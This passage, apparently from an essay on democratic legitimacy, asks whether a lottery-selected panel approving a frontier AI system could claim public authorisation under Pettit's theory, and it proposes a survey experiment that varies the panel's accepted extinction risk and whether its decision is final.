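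Public reactions also affect whether a panel can claim to speak for other people. Suppose a panel approves a frontier system and publishes its reasons, and a careful survey then finds that 80 per cent of the public reject both the decision and the panel's right to make it. The organisers could still say that the members had learned things other people had not, but they could hardly say that the panel spoke for the public or that people had authorised the lottery, as Pettit's theory requires. Existing experiments have found nothing close to such a rejection, but they also give no sign that people want a panel to have the final word.

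Researchers could test this before any government gave a panel real power. They could tell respondents that a panel had voted 90 to 60 to approve an AI system, and vary the chance of extinction the panel had accepted from one in a million to one in ten. Some respondents could be told that the decision was final, and others that a referendum would follow. If acceptance fell sharply as the risk rose, the welfare experiments would be a poor guide to how people would react to a panel's decision on AI.
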